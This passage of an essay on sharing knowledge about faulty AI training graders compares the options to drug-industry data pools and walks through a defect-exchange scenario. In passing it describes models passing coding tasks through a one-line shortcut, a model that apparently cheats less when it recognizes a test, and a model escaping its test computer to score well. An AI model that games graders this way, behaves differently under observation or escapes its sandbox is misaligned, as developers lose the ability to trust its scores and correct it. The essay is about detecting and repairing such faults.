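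Companies join because knowing how patients on the standard treatment usually fare helps them judge how many patients a trial needs. One member raised the statistical power of a trial's control arm (its chance of detecting a real effect) from 90 to 95 per cent while cutting the sample by 15 per cent, which means fewer patients have to take a placebo. Members seem to find the pool useful, since use of the platform that hosts it more than doubled in 2025, according to TransCelerate's *Annual Report 2025*.

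Only member companies can use TransCelerate's platform. Project Data Sphere, which a group of chief executives started for cancer research, is far more open. *Drug resistant cells with very large proliferative potential grow exponentially*, a study of prostate cancer, used control-arm data from eleven Project Data Sphere trials and reports that anyone could get the data with a simple application. An open pool lets outsiders ask questions that no contributing company had thought of, but a company can get the same benefits without contributing.

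Both pools avoid the most sensitive information, because data from patients on a placebo reveal almost nothing about a new drug. Similarly, *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* reports that companies in eTRANSAFE, a project to share data on drug safety, were willing to share data on untreated control animals. They were most protective of chemical structures, the diseases and proteins they were targeting, and in some cases particular toxic effects, especially rare ones.

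A rare toxic effect may be what another company most needs to know about. An AI pool could likewise fill up with harmless environments while the companies kept their worst failures to themselves. But the drug companies' worry was that a finding could be traced to a particular product. A report on a faulty grader can leave out the task and its subject, so sharing it is more like sharing data on control animals than sharing a chemical structure.

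### What AI companies share now

Prime Intellect, which sells computing and training services, shares complete environments through its Environments Hub. A typical environment contains a set of tasks, the tools the model may use and the scoring rules, so anyone can inspect how the model is graded. The Hub has more than 2,500 environments from its community, according to the company's *Own Your Intelligence*. When it launched the Hub, Prime Intellect argued that open models would fall further behind if good environments remained expensive and closed.

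Prime Intellect can afford to give environments away because it earns money from people who train models on them. Its annualized revenue is more than $100 million, according to Intel Capital, one of its investors. The Hub contains only what people choose to publish, so it does not open up the exclusive environments that leading AI companies buy.

OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face started, gives developers a common way to package and publish environments. Inspect Evals is a public collection of evaluations for Inspect, the testing software made by Britain's AI Security Institute. These projects make it easier for one developer to run another's work, and people who find a fault can report it publicly.

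Under other arrangements, companies share findings but keep their environments private. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in AI models. That agreement doesn't clearly cover a grader that can be fooled by a shortcut, unless the shortcut is also a security hole. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with their own safety evaluations and published the results. Such tests of finished models might show that a model cheats, but not which training environment taught it to.

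For faults in private training environments, engineers still depend mostly on what their rivals publish, and Cotra found that such reports often lack the detail they need. Four arrangements could spread more of this knowledge:

| Arrangement | Who learns what | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Open environments | Everyone sees the tasks, graders and known faults | The publisher, or a government or charity |
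| Confidential exchange of defect reports | Members learn how a type of grader failed and how to repair it | Members, through fees and staff time |
| Trusted body that runs private tests | Each company learns its own result and the average | Members or a government |
| Exclusivity that expires | Later buyers get the whole environment | The first buyer pays most, and later buyers pay less |

### Open environments

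Open environments are the easiest to check, as SWE-bench Verified showed, but many will be poor. A researcher at one AI company complained to Barber and Denain that suppliers use AI to rush out buggy copies of websites, leaving "a large amount of useless bad environments". A free collection has even less money for checking than a supplier with a paying customer. Small payments to people who find and fix faults would help, and Prime Intellect already offers bounties for building environments.

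Some of those bounties are for environments based on well-known benchmarks, so they can lead to contamination. Publishers could label each environment as suitable for training or for testing, but they can't force anyone to respect the label. It is more practical to assume that developers will train on everything public and to keep separate tests private.

Companies that use the same environments also share blind spots. Suppose six companies each have their own grader, and each grader has a 10 per cent chance of missing a particular kind of cheating. If the graders fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, compared with 10 per cent if all six companies use the same grader. The true difference is smaller, because engineers copy one another's methods and real graders are therefore not independent. The difference is still a good reason for a shared collection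 to have several graders for the same kind of task, written by people who have not seen each other's work.

Some environments should not be public. One that trains a model to break into computer networks could give an attacker practice material and a way to measure progress. However, leaving such environments out of an open collection prevents outsiders from checking the graders for some of the most dangerous skills.

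### A confidential exchange of defect reports

An exchange would let companies warn one another without releasing their environments. The following example is invented, but it uses the leap-year fault from the calendar task.

An engineer at company A notices that a model has passed the task with the one-line shortcut for February 2024. The engineer searches A's other coding tasks and finds 60 whose hidden tests also check only the example in the prompt. A adds more examples to those tests and tells its supplier.

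A then sends the exchange a short report explaining that a test can be too easy to fool if it checks only the example in the prompt. A company should look for this fault by running passing solutions on other examples, and repair it by adding examples that the model has not seen. The report leaves out calendars, the supplier and the number of tasks.

The exchange's staff build a small task with the same fault and confirm that the method finds it. They remove A's name and send the report to the other members. Company B, which uses a different supplier, tries the method on 3,000 of its own tasks. In 140 of them, some solutions that had passed now fail. B's engineers read these solutions, because a new test can be wrong too, and conclude that 90 graders are faulty. They repair them before the next training run.

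B also has to check whether its model has already learned to cheat. It gives the model new tasks with the old kind of test and compares its cheating rate with that of a copy saved before training on the 90 tasks. If the rate has risen, B can retrain the earlier copy with the repaired graders. Finally, B tells the exchange that it found the fault, which helps the staff judge how common the fault is.

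The weak point in this arrangement is A's incentive to write the report. Suppose writing it costs A $20,000 in staff time and saves five other companies $100,000 each. A's competitors gain $500,000, but A gains nothing from the report because it has already repaired its own graders. A will write it only if it expects useful reports in return, and every member would prefer to read reports without writing any.

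The exchange could require each member to check a random sample of its graders every three months, by an agreed method, and report the results even if it found no faults. Counting reports instead would not solve the problem, because members could send in trivial ones. The exchange could also charge lower fees to members whose reports others found most useful. MELLODDY could not easily do that, because its server never received information about who had contributed what, but the exchange's staff would know where each report came from.

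Competition law is another reason companies hesitate to talk to rivals. In the United States and the European Union, companies can break the law by exchanging prices, purchasing plans or product plans that help them coordinate. The report above contains none of these. Naming the supplier would be riskier, because most suppliers depend on a few AI companies. If all of those companies stopped buying from one supplier after reading the same report, the supplier could complain of a boycott. Leaving names out reduces this risk, but it also lets a careless supplier keep its reputation.

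Clear limits on use would also help. TransCelerate allows members to use shared data for specified purposes, such as designing studies, with separate legal rules for each kind of data. A defect exchange could let members use its reports only to find and repair faults, employ staff who work for none of the members, and admit smaller developers on the same terms as large ones. Companies would still want a competition authority to review the rules first.

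Some reports will contain dangerous details. If a model gets a high score by escaping its test computer, a precise account of how it did so is also a guide for hackers. The exchange should send that account first to whoever can fix the vulnerability, and give other members only a general warning until the fix is ready.

Members may also fear that the reports they receive will be used against them in court. A company that received a report, ignored it and later released a harmful model would find it hard to claim ignorance. That accountability is a good reason for the public to want an exchange, but it may deter companies from joining. A law could require the largest developers to take part, so that they could not avoid this legal risk by staying out.

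### A trusted body that runs private tests

A government institute or a non-profit could look for the effects of faulty graders without seeing anybody's environments. It would write its own tasks with deliberate weaknesses, such as a test that checks only the example in the prompt, and count how often each company's model exploited them. A company whose model did so often would learn that something in its training had rewarded cheating.

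If the body published only the average, it would face the same problem as MELLODDY when a company joined or left. Suppose six companies' models cheat in 10 per cent of attempts on average, and the average rises to 12 per cent when a seventh company joins. Provided the first six results have not changed, anyone can work out the newcomer's rate:

7 × 12 − 6 × 10 = 24 per cent.

The body could admit companies in groups or publish only broad ranges. It could also name every company and its result, which would be better for the public and put more pressure on the worst performer. But companies are less likely to volunteer for a named ranking, so a law would probably have to require it.

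The tests would quickly become unreliable. Unless the body runs each model on its own computers, the company can see the tasks and train on them. Models may also cheat less when they recognize a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 seems to. If every company tunes its models to pass the same body's tests, all of the models may keep the kinds of cheating that those tests miss. The body would need a steady supply of new tasks, preferably from several groups of authors, which makes this the most expensive of the four arrangements to maintain.

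Federated learning would let the companies use their real records. They could jointly train a model to spot cheating while each company's records of attempts stayed on its own computers. MELLODDY shows that competitors can do this kind of joint training safely enough to satisfy their own security staff. The difficult part is agreeing on what counts as cheating. The ten drug companies in MELLODDY had to follow one manual for preparing their data. If one company labelled clever solutions as cheats, or cheats as clever solutions, the shared detector would be worse for everybody, and the others could not inspect that company's records to find out why.

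### Exclusivity that expires

A supplier could sell an environment exclusively to one company for a year, then sell it to others. The buyer would get a head start, and the supplier would not depend entirely on a single sale.

This should cost the buyer less than permanent exclusivity. Suppose an environment sells for $500,000 without exclusivity and $2 million with it. If the supplier expects to earn another $375,000 by selling it to three more companies after a year, at $125,000 each, it could accept $1.625 million from the first buyer and be no worse off. By then, the buyer may also have released a model whose abilities show roughly what it was training for, so the later sales would reveal less.

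But environments go out of date quickly, so the later buyers would mostly be smaller developers and researchers. The first buyer would also have to stop using the environment as a private test once others could train on it.

Faults in graders stay relevant for longer than the tasks do. For example, the leaked repository history in SWE-bench Verified turned up again in SWE-bench Pro. There is little reason to make other customers wait a year to learn about such faults. The first buyer may also repair its own copy without telling the supplier, who would then sell the faulty version to everyone else. A contract with expiring exclusivity should therefore require the buyer to report grader faults to the supplier as it finds them, and let the supplier warn its other customers immediately.
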